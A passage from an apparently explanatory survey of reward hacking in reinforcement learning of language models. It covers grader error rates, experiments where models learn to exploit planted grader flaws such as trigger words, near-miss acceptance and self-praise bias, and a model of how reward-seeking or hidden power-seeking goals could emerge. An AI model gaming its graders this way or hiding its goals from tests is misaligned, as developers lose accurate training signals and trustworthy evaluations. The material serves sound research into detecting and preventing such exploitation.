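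The second theorem is that some useful unhackable reward always exists if the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to it, excluding a degenerate case in which all the policies lie along a single line.

Under this definition, a loss of 0.05 counts the same as a disaster, whether or not training would ever reach the worse policy. In the example, the highest-scoring policy is still the best one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a reward that correlates with the intended one is hackable only if maximizing it gives a worse result than the policy the designers started with.

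### Random errors and the speed of learning

Let α be a pass/fail grader's false-positive rate and β its false-negative rate. If its errors are random, a good output's average score is 1 − β and a bad output's is α. The difference between them is

J = 1 − α − β

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdict is unrelated to quality. As Gupta and Joshi explain, subtracting the group's mean score removes the part of the score that good and bad outputs share, leaving the correct learning signal multiplied by J. The speed of learning is therefore proportional to J, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this.

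Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what follows for training. They treat each question as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering, some good and some bad. In the simplest case, with one of each, the share p of bad answers changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If J is above zero, p shrinks toward zero. At J = 0, training has no consistent direction, and below zero it makes the model steadily worse. On this account random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J stays positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that a grader with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

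They tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping some of the test results. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training. Each accuracy below is an average over five runs of 1,410 steps:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
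| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that a worsening model may write longer answers that hit the length limit and automatically score zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. The runs were too short to show whether every grader with a positive J leads to the same final accuracy.

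The two rows with J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine how fast the model learns. On a question that the model gets right 13% of the time, the grader with only false negatives passes about 4% of attempts. The scores hardly vary, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the effect of each pass. By the formula, the model then learns more than twice as fast as it would from the grader with only false positives. With groups of eight answers, the size used in the experiment, the advantage is closer to 25%, because many groups contain no passing answer.

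The prediction about final accuracy also has exceptions. A KL penalty stops the model partway, at a point that depends on J, so random errors lower final accuracy as well as learning speed. If the model never writes a correct answer to a question, even a perfect grader has nothing to reinforce. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

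*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* applies the theory to test suites that naturally accept some wrong programs but keep J well above zero. Training didn't amplify the wrong programs, whose share drifted down in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks identifiable in advance from the tests.

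An average J can hide this kind of structure because it treats all bad outputs as equally likely to pass. For example, a grader with a 5% false-positive rate and a 2% false-negative rate has a J of 0.93, but a loophole that always passes still scores slightly better than a correct solution. Whether training then favors the loophole depends largely on how often the model encounters it.

### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

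Even among outputs that deserve their scores, initial frequency matters. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the most common correct way of answering at the start eventually crowds out the other correct ones. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the same "rich-get-richer" effect in another simple setup, where the result of training can depend on which strategies the model tries first.

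Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use this effect to sort grader errors by what they do to training. A language model gives each possible output a number, its *logit*, and converts these numbers into probabilities. In the simplest version of their analysis, training changes an output's logit at the rate

probability of the output × (its score − the current average score)

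An error therefore usually does little harm if the output still scores below the average. For example, if the average is 0.5, it hardly matters whether a terrible answer gets 0 or 0.1. The exception is an error that pushes the best output below the average.

Errors on outputs that the model almost never writes also have little effect. Shang and colleagues prove this even for an idealized algorithm that takes every possible output into account. But their proof applies only to outputs whose starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a loophole that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

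Some grader errors can speed up training. Suppose the best output deserves a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all the others −1. The model writes the mediocre output 30% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, so the average score is −0.44. With accurate scores, the mediocre output's logit grows at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast as the best output's, which grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. Once the model writes the mediocre output almost every time, there is too little variation to learn from, and progress stalls. A grader that wrongly gave the mediocre output −1 would prevent this stall. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

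The proof uses a simplified model with a single question and exact knowledge of how each change affects the average score. To test whether the result holds in practice, Shang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting a response with a verb. One grader gave half a point for each instruction followed, and another gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing grader. When the two were about equally easy, the model usually learned both with either grader. In some further runs, it learned both quickly with partial credit but failed to do so with the all-or-nothing grader.

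The same error can thus help one model and hinder another, so designers can't judge a grader only by how often it is wrong. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and tried to predict which reward model would give the best results. Ignoring errors that are harmless according to the theory usually improved the predictions, but the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed below 0.4.

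### Which way of thinking training favors

These models treat training as selecting outputs. But an AI can reach the same output by different kinds of reasoning, and the difference may matter on later tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model addresses this reasoning by treating an AI's decisions as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the AI that influence what it does. A pattern can be as narrow as adding a closing bracket after an opening one, or as broad as choosing whatever will score well.

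You can predict whether a pattern will gain influence by working out what behavior it would cause and how that behavior would affect the pattern's future influence. In basic reinforcement learning, that effect comes through reward, since training strengthens whatever computations led to high-scoring actions.

Suppose a coding model's reward combines the number of tests passed with a reward model's rating, and some of the tests are wrong. A pattern that aims at reward will outscore one that aims at correct code. A collection of habits could score equally well, and so could a model that wants power later and scores well now to keep its influence.

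Reward alone doesn't determine which of these a model ends up with, so Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to updating a prior belief with evidence. Reward is the evidence, and the prior covers everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely. For example, the text a model first learned from may make some motives more natural to it, and habits may need less reasoning than working out what the grader wants. They expect real models to fall short of the maximum reward, partly because many of the behaviors that would earn it never occur in training.

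They also give a reason to expect broad patterns to beat narrow ones. When a model meets a new kind of task, it may have no suitable habit but can still predict what would score well. Training then strengthens the general pattern of acting on such predictions. The argument is weaker if developers use only a few graders.

Developers also select models by testing them, which can work against reward-seeking. For example, they could credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, then retrain any model that accepts. A model whose only goal is the current reward would accept, but one whose goal is to keep its influence might refuse, so the test could favor models that hide their goals.

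The behavioral selection model doesn't cover cases where early accidents determine which behaviors a model ever tries, or where a model changes its own aims by reflecting on them. It can also be unclear whether training has changed a motive or a belief. Suppose a model loses points because it won't hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Training might make it care more about passing tests, or convince it that its developers want hard-coded answers. Either change raises the score, but the two would lead to different behavior if the developers later made it clear that they didn't want hard-coding.

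### A toy model of how reward-seeking emerges

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, turns part of this picture into equations. It divides a model's attempts into those that use reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. In each *environment*, meaning a type of training task with its own grader,

expected reward = q × s_R + (1 − q) × s_L

where q is the probability that an attempt uses reward-seeking reasoning. The *reward-seeking skill*, s_R, is the average reward on those attempts. The *local skill*, s_L, is the average reward on all the others. The difference s_R − s_L is the *skill gap*.

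If training adjusts all three quantities in the direction that raises expected reward, the model uses reward-seeking more when the skill gap is positive, while each skill improves in proportion to how often the model practices it. A skill's *learnability* is how fast it improves for a given amount of practice.

Suppose q starts at 1%, reward-seeking attempts earn 0.6 on average, and the others earn 0.4. Because 99% of the practice goes to the local skill, it catches up before q rises noticeably if both skills are equally learnable. So in a single environment, reward-seeking can lose even though it starts with a large advantage.

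Additional environments help reward-seeking if what the model learns in one carries over to the others, which the essay calls *transfer*. Asking what the grader wants may be useful everywhere, while a trick for parsing dates is useful only for dates. In the extreme case where reward-seeking transfers completely and local skills don't transfer at all, training on N similar environments makes reward-seeking improve N times as fast, while each local skill improves no faster than before.

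The *critical diversity* is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. With the numbers above, and with every part of the model learning equally fast, it is roughly 50. If q starts at 0.1% instead, it is roughly 500. While q is small, the result depends on N × q, so if reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, it needs ten times as many environments to win. The essay's simulations of up to 10,000 environments, which differed in their skills and in how well learning transferred between them, showed a similar pattern.

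These results assume that reward-seeking has higher average skill than the alternatives and transfers at least as well. The equations also add up transfer from different environments as separate contributions, and they leave out the possibility that local skills improve reward-seeking. A reader of the essay pointed out that reward-seeking might depend on the local skills in each environment, in which case training might do little to favor it. For example, knowing what a grader wants from a proof is of little use to a model that can't write proofs. The essay warns against taking the details too seriously.

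### Where the skill gap comes from

The equations take the skill gap as given, but it can have two sources. One is predictable grader error, which lets a model that reasons about the grader find loopholes. The other is better guessing at the designers' unstated requirements.

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the average of a list. A model might by default divide the sum by the length, and the program would crash on an empty list. A model that predicts what the tests will check may handle the empty list, which raises its score and gives users a better program.

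Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks by habit and 70 by reasoning about the grader. Of the ten extra passes, eight come from meeting unstated requirements and two from bad outputs that the grader accepts. If the designers fix every grader error, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to eight. Training could therefore favor predicting the grader even if the grader never made a mistake.

The comparison changes if the alternative is an intent-following policy instead of a set of habits. A model that reasons about what the user would want may also handle the empty list. If it meets the same eight requirements, reasoning about the grader scores only two points higher, and fixing the grader removes that difference. Which kind of reasoning prevails then depends on how often the model uses each at the start, how quickly each improves and how well each transfers. Predicting the grader might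 keep an advantage if the model has more information about typical tests than about what users want.

The toy model counts every attempt without reward-seeking as local, so it groups intent-following with narrow habits. But asking what the user wants is also useful in many environments. If it transfers as well as asking what the grader wants, extra environments speed up both equally. The critical diversity argument is therefore a reason to expect general reasoning to replace habits, but not a reason to expect that reasoning to be about the grader.

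*Physics of RL* proposes testing its equations on small language models in which researchers can measure or set the skill gap, learnability and transfer. These experiments could show whether training favors predicting the grader over predicting intent only if they measured attempts to follow intent separately from habits.

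## Training experiments with errors inserted into the grader

The models of training depend on quantities that researchers can rarely measure, because they don't know r* for most tasks. They can avoid this problem by choosing a task that a program can grade correctly, such as arithmetic, and corrupting the scores in a known way. They then train a model on the corrupted scores and test it with the correct ones, so they know which rewards were correct.

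### Flipping scores at random

The simplest corruption is to reverse some scores. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four answers to each. They flipped all four scores for a random share of the problems, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. With 40% of problems flipped, accuracy on a separate set of problems rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for training on correct scores. With 50% flipped, the model failed to learn.

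A flip rate of p makes the false-positive and false-negative rates both equal to p, so J = 1 − 2p. J is therefore 0.2 at a flip rate of 40% and zero at 50%, so both results fit Rad and colleagues' prediction that learning stops when J reaches zero. In the same experiment, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed while J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning, since it also did poorly with correct scores.

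Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, scored each program by the share of its three tests that it passed, and flipped the results for whole groups of 16 programs. With correct tests the model scored 0.890. Its score was within 0.01 of that at flip rates up to 20% and 0.02 lower at 30%, although three to six runs at each rate are too few to rule out somewhat larger losses. The best score fell by 0.08 at a flip rate of 40% and by 0.30 at 50%.

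The GRPO formula explains why whole-group flips do so little harm. Flipping every score in a group reverses every advantage in it, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 0.2, the average push is 60% as strong as it should be and still points in the right direction.

Flipping the results of individual programs did more damage than flipping those of whole groups. At a flip rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 with no flips, although J is 0.8 for both kinds of flip. If 2 of 16 programs are good, individual flips leave an average of 1.8 good programs with a passing score and add 1.4 bad ones, so nearly half of the programs that training reinforces are bad. Whole-group flips leave nine groups in ten with no errors. Lv and colleagues had expected the reverse, and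 flipped whole questions because they thought individual flips would only slow training. Plesner and colleagues made only two runs with individual flips on this model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Lv and colleagues suggest that training tolerates flips because even responses with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and gave 0.025 points, up to a total of 1, for each appearance of any of 40 phrases that a successfully trained model often used, such as "First I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%. It then fell because the model went back over its reasoning so many times that it reached the length limit before giving an answer. The phrases accompanied correct answers at first, so rewarding them worked well enough until the model overused them.

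Some of this tolerance may come from what the models already knew. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which random scores raised the accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the same test, compared with 29.1 points for correct scores. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, that model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, so it had probably seen many of them before.

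Coin flips also differ from the mistakes in a real answer key, which reward the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore dispute the claim that training is robust. They replaced correct answers in the key with wrong answers from a language model. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of it was wrong. These figures may understate the harm, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Methods that correct for random errors gave no significant improvement.

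Plesner and colleagues saw a larger loss when they replaced the tests with a language-model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 0.704 with a judge of 4 billion. After that, the programs trained with the smaller judge got worse while its scores for them kept rising. These are single runs, and the judges differ in more than their error rates, but a model that had learned something about the smaller judge's mistakes would produce this pattern.

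### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues inserted such learnable errors deliberately. Their task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four answers per question. The models started with about 20% of answers correct. After training, they scored as follows on a separate set of 500 questions:

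| What the grader got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected right answers that used a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
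| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into *delay*, *plateau* and *collapse*. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up at about the same accuracy. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays. However, when the grader rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo was still 13 points behind after 500 steps.

A model can often learn to avoid a systematic false negative. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that kept the language detector from identifying them as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic. They could not have done so if the grader had rejected every answer to a whole class of questions, because no way of answering those questions would have earned a reward.

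In a plateau, accuracy rises but levels off too early. When the grader accepted near misses, its false-positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then scored 1, so the model had nothing more to learn from.

In a collapse, unlike a plateau, the model gets worse at the task. The two trigger words, which the grader accepted equally, illustrate the difference. Models trained with "Certainly" as the trigger put the word at the start of an answer and then did the arithmetic, usually correctly. Models trained with "python" wrote something resembling a program and then made up its output, which is a bad way to do arithmetic.

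### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*:

C(t) = the average of A*_i over all answers that contain trigger t

where A*_i is the advantage that answer *i* would get from a correct grader. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, so a correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one −0.6. If four answers contain the trigger and three of those are correct, C is about +1.2. If only one is correct, the same share as in the whole group, C is zero. If none is correct, C is about −0.6.

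They then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase the grader accepted | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

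Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus even when rare, because they spread along with the correct answers that contained them. Phrases with a negative advantage led to collapse if common and died out if rare. The model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

Shang and colleagues' equation for logits suggests why the initial frequency matters. Correct answers and wrong answers with the trigger both score 1, so each kind gains in proportion to how often the model already writes it. OLMo got about 16% of its answers right at the start, so correct answers began with 2.7 times the growth rate of answers containing "let me verify", but only 1.3 times that of answers containing "reason step by".

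A trigger that the model never produces has no effect on training. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during the experiment, and it learned as if the grader were correct. Other triggers are hard for the model to produce reliably. When the grader accepted wrong answers of a certain length, its false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%, and the error mostly just slowed training. The error had a stronger effect when that length was close to what the model would have written anyway.

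The trigger's success rate matters too. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training slowed down a lot but didn't fully collapse, and the Qwen run began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models stopped using the trigger and learned almost normally. This fits the earlier rule that a loophole increases reward only if the grader accepts it more often than the model's own solution. A trigger that works half the time would increase the reward of a model that is right 20% of the time, but not of one that is right 80% of the time.

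Repeating the main runs with three random seeds gave the same outcomes, as did using a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Two other training algorithms did too, apart from a slight late decline in one case.

### A smaller error that did more harm

The grader that accepted near misses allowed answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses on one side only, for example only answers that were slightly too high. This halved the range of accepted wrong answers and so lowered the grader's initial false-positive rate, but the models, especially OLMo, ended up less accurate than with the two-sided version.

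Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model's answers scatter up to 3 above or below the number it aims at. If the grader accepts anything from 90 to 110, the model always passes by aiming at 100, so it has no incentive to aim elsewhere, though it also has none to be more exact. If the grader accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 fails about half the time and aiming at 105 always passes, so training pushes the model to overestimate.

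Designers who can't use a correct grader on every step might use one occasionally. With a correct grader on one step in ten, the plateaus mostly turned into delays. The "python" runs still collapsed, though slightly more slowly, and only a correct grader on every second step prevented the collapse.

Even where this worked, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty grader then gave every answer the same score, so the models learned only from the steps with the correct grader. A designer looking only at accuracy would see a successful repair, although the models would still have the habit the faulty grader taught them.

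### Which flaw a model exploits first

A real grader may have many flaws at once, and designers want to know which to fix. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied language-model judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 types of worthless answer on 471 problems. The types included lone symbols, random characters, unsupported claims of correctness and opening words with no solution after them.

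The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never wrote such answers on its own, with only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers belonging to any of the 14 types. Lyu and colleagues therefore left the judges unchanged and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, with some replaced by worthless answers. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated among the types between runs.

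Before training, the researchers recorded each type's exposure, which is its frequency times its acceptance rate. Each of the 36 main runs lasted 300 steps, with 256 answers per step. They counted a type as exploited when the share of test answers that used it to fool the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

This happened in 12 runs. The type the model exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and was the type the model wrote most often in only 2. The gap between exposure and false-positive rate was smaller when all flaws were compared across the 24 runs with the four main judges. An exploited flaw outranked an unexploited one 97.4% of the time by exposure and 93.7% of the time by false-positive rate. A list of the judge's flaws is therefore already a useful warning, but it is less reliable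 for predicting which flaw will take over.

Six further runs tested the product more directly. Each started from a model whose fine-tuning data contained only two types, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that one type had higher exposure and the other had either higher frequency or a higher false-positive rate. The type with higher exposure won in all six runs.

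Exposure also explains why a more accurate judge can be riskier. In samples with equal numbers of good and bad answers, one judge graded 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers correctly, while the model that judge was built from graded 93.3% correctly. But the more accurate judge accepted a lone symbol as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate one. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the less accurate judge in one.

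### Estimating when exploitation begins

In the main runs, the model never exploited a flaw that started with fewer than 1.92 accepted answers per step, an exposure of about 0.75%. Above that level, exploitation began sooner the higher the exposure. The first exploited flaws roughly followed

t = 281 / x^1.03

where x is the initial number of accepted answers per step and t is the step at which exploitation begins. Doubling the exposure therefore cuts the wait by about half.

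Suppose a model gives a worthless answer in 2% of its attempts and the judge accepts that answer 60% of the time. The answer's exposure is 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2%, or an average of 3.07 accepted answers in 256 attempts. Using the formula, the predicted start of exploitation is about step 90, with a 90% range from step 47 to step 165. In the six two-flaw runs, exploitation began at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, which would put the start here between steps 55 and 65.

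An exposure of 1.92 accepted answers per step isn't a safe limit, because longer runs might lead to exploitation of weaker flaws. By the formula, a flaw with that exposure would take over at around step 144, and one with a single accepted answer per step at step 281. Because every run used 256 answers per step, the results can't show whether the threshold is 1.92 accepted answers or 0.75% of all answers, which would matter to a company that uses much larger steps.

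The level also doesn't apply once one flaw has taken over. In three of the two-flaw runs, the second flaw later displaced the first, although it had started with only 0.89 to 1.46 accepted answers per step. When the first flaw fills most of a group, the group's average score approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that flaw, so only something the judge accepts more often can gain an advantage. Initial exposure decides which flaw spreads first, but the false-positive rate has more influence on which one replaces it.

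### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On the easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, some flaws didn't spread despite exposures as high as 9.4 accepted answers per step.

GRPO accounts for most of the difference. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, and each accepted answer got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two-thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. A worthless answer that a judge accepts 60% of the time therefore scores much better than average on hard problems and slightly worse than average on easy ones.

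The same comparison explains a failed prediction. In four extra runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw with a fixed rule and used exposure to predict which flaw would take over. They were right in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted flaw 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of the model's ordinary answers, so the flaw offered almost no advantage and didn't spread.

This supports the earlier argument that exploits should cluster on the tasks that are hardest for the model. It also means that the same flaw in the same judge can be harmless with one set of problems and widely exploited with another. However, the evidence is narrow, since it comes from one small model and 14 known flaws, and the 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned versions of that model. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources.

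### Biases that accompany good work

On open-ended tasks, a judge's flaw is more likely to be a misplaced preference than a willingness to accept empty answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a judge with a preference they could control. One language model scored each answer against a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria. A second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions:

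| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A specific format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health | A specific format | Never | – |
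| Instructions | Blessings | Never | – |

The *odds ratio* compares the odds that a good answer has the feature with the odds that a bad one does, measured over the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. The model was slowest to exploit self-praise, which was clearly more common in bad answers. This resembles the finding about conditional advantage, since training on the rubric score makes features that accompany good answers more common. Wang and colleagues suspect the model never exploited the last two biases because it hardly ever wrote answers with those features in those tasks, which would have kept the biases' exposure near zero.

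A larger bonus made the model find a bias sooner but didn't change the order in which it found them. How fast the behavior then spread depended on how hard it was to produce. When asked directly, the model produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. On the instruction tasks, the share of answers in that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

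The bias toward self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. On a test of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with an unbiased judge. It scored 44.4 when the judge gave a bonus for specific words, 43.2 when the bonus was for blessings, and 36.1 when it was for self-praise. Self-praise was also the most harmful bias in the instruction tasks. A trial run of 300 steps would therefore have revealed most of the milder biases but missed the worst one. This comparison rests on only six runs, so later discovery may not generally mean greater harm.

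Wang and colleagues also tested whether an observer could detect exploitation without knowing the bias. They gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each run. The agent compared early answers with late ones and located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

### Errors that follow the model's own answers

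The errors so far followed fixed rules, but some graders' errors change with the model. One method of training without an answer key gives a score of 1 to whichever answer the model writes most often. If that answer is right, every score is correct. But suppose 10 of 16 answers give the same wrong number, 4 are right and 2 are wrong in other ways. The method rewards the 10 and rejects the 4, so 14 of the 16 scores are wrong.

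In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic and added errors to correct scores. To separate the effects of these errors, they varied how much error there was, whether it mostly rewarded wrong answers or rejected right ones, and how closely the scores followed the model's current answers. More error lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones.

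Tying the scores to the model's own answers reinforced its most common answer, which helped on questions where that answer was right and hurt where it was wrong. Errors that are independent of the model's answers reward many different wrong answers, so no single one gains much. Errors that track the model's answers keep rewarding the same wrong answer, which becomes more common and then earns still more reward. When Tan and colleagues trained models entirely on the models' own majority answers, errors accumulated this way, and training increasingly rewarded wrong answers. A judge that shares the model's misconceptions could have a similar effect, even without information about how often the model gives each answer.

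### Habits or knowledge of the grader

Experiments with inserted errors can show when training reinforces a particular error, because the experimenters control the error and can measure the harm. But a model can learn what triggers the error without learning anything general about its grader. For example, a model that learns to start every answer with "Certainly" may have learned only a narrow habit.

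The details of these experiments mostly suggest that the models learned habits rather than an understanding of the grader. With the "python" grader, the models adopted the whole style of answer in which the word tended to appear, including the made-up results, because training reinforced everything that came with the word. A model that understood the grader could have added "python" to an otherwise normal solution and kept its ability to do arithmetic.

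Exposure's success as a predictor supports the same conclusion. A policy that could predict a judge's verdicts would choose the flaw that the judge accepts most often, however rarely it had used that flaw before. In half of the runs with exploitation, the model first adopted a different flaw that it already wrote more often. Later switches to flaws with higher acceptance rates don't require the model to understand the judge either, because ordinary reinforcement favors whatever scores better, as long as the model still sometimes produces it.

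The same trigger worked on every question in these experiments, so a general model of the grader would have added little. Suppose loopholes account for 2% of a model's answers and always succeed. If the model uses a single loophole, it yields an average of 5.1 accepted answers in a training step of 256, well above the level at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation. If the model uses 20 loopholes equally often, each yields only 0.26, and none is likely to spread as a habit. But if the model finds them all by working out what the grader will accept on each task, every success rewards that reasoning, so training could still strengthen it. Measuring each loophole's exposure separately would miss this.

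Such a model might also use a loophole it had never tried before. An audit of its answers before training would then measure that loophole's exposure as zero, and the predicted start of exploitation would be far too late.

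## Audits of the errors in graders that are actually used

Experiments with planted errors show which kinds of error change a model, but not how common those kinds are in the graders people train with. Auditors measure this by collecting outputs, working out which ones are really good, and counting the grader's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi bring together many of the published rates:

| Grader | What it graded | False positives | False negatives | J |
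|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Medical answers | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Science answers | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B) | Mathematics, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

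The MATH-500 judge and the reward model have similar values of J, so a policy would learn from them at similar speeds if all these errors were random. But the judge accepts a third of wrong answers, and each of those is a possible loophole. The reward model's errors are mostly failures to give points that a policy has earned.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type. Answer checkers, unit tests and judges still have clear tendencies.

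### Answer checkers mostly reject good answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on a strong open model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They compared the checkers' verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which had agreed closely with two people on 1,000 examples. At least 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 78% to 95% of the right answers. On a dataset of more general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of the right answers. In one typical error, a checker rejected an angle of 45° because the answer key had π/4.

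*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected and found that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. This widely quoted figure is a share of the rejected answers, so it doesn't measure how often the checker rejected correct ones. The model had written four answers to each of roughly 250,000 problems. If nearly all the other answers were correct and accepted, the checker rejected about 10% of correct answers, much like the rule-based checker in the table.

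Whether a checker accepts a correct answer can depend more on the checker's setup than on the mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 correct answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a period, so any rejection was a mistake and nobody had to judge the results. Four checker setups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Two of the setups were configurations of the same software library, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of cases. In the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. These results show that "we used a standard math checker" doesn't tell readers enough about how answers were graded. They don't estimate error rates in training, because models don't produce all these rewrites equally often.

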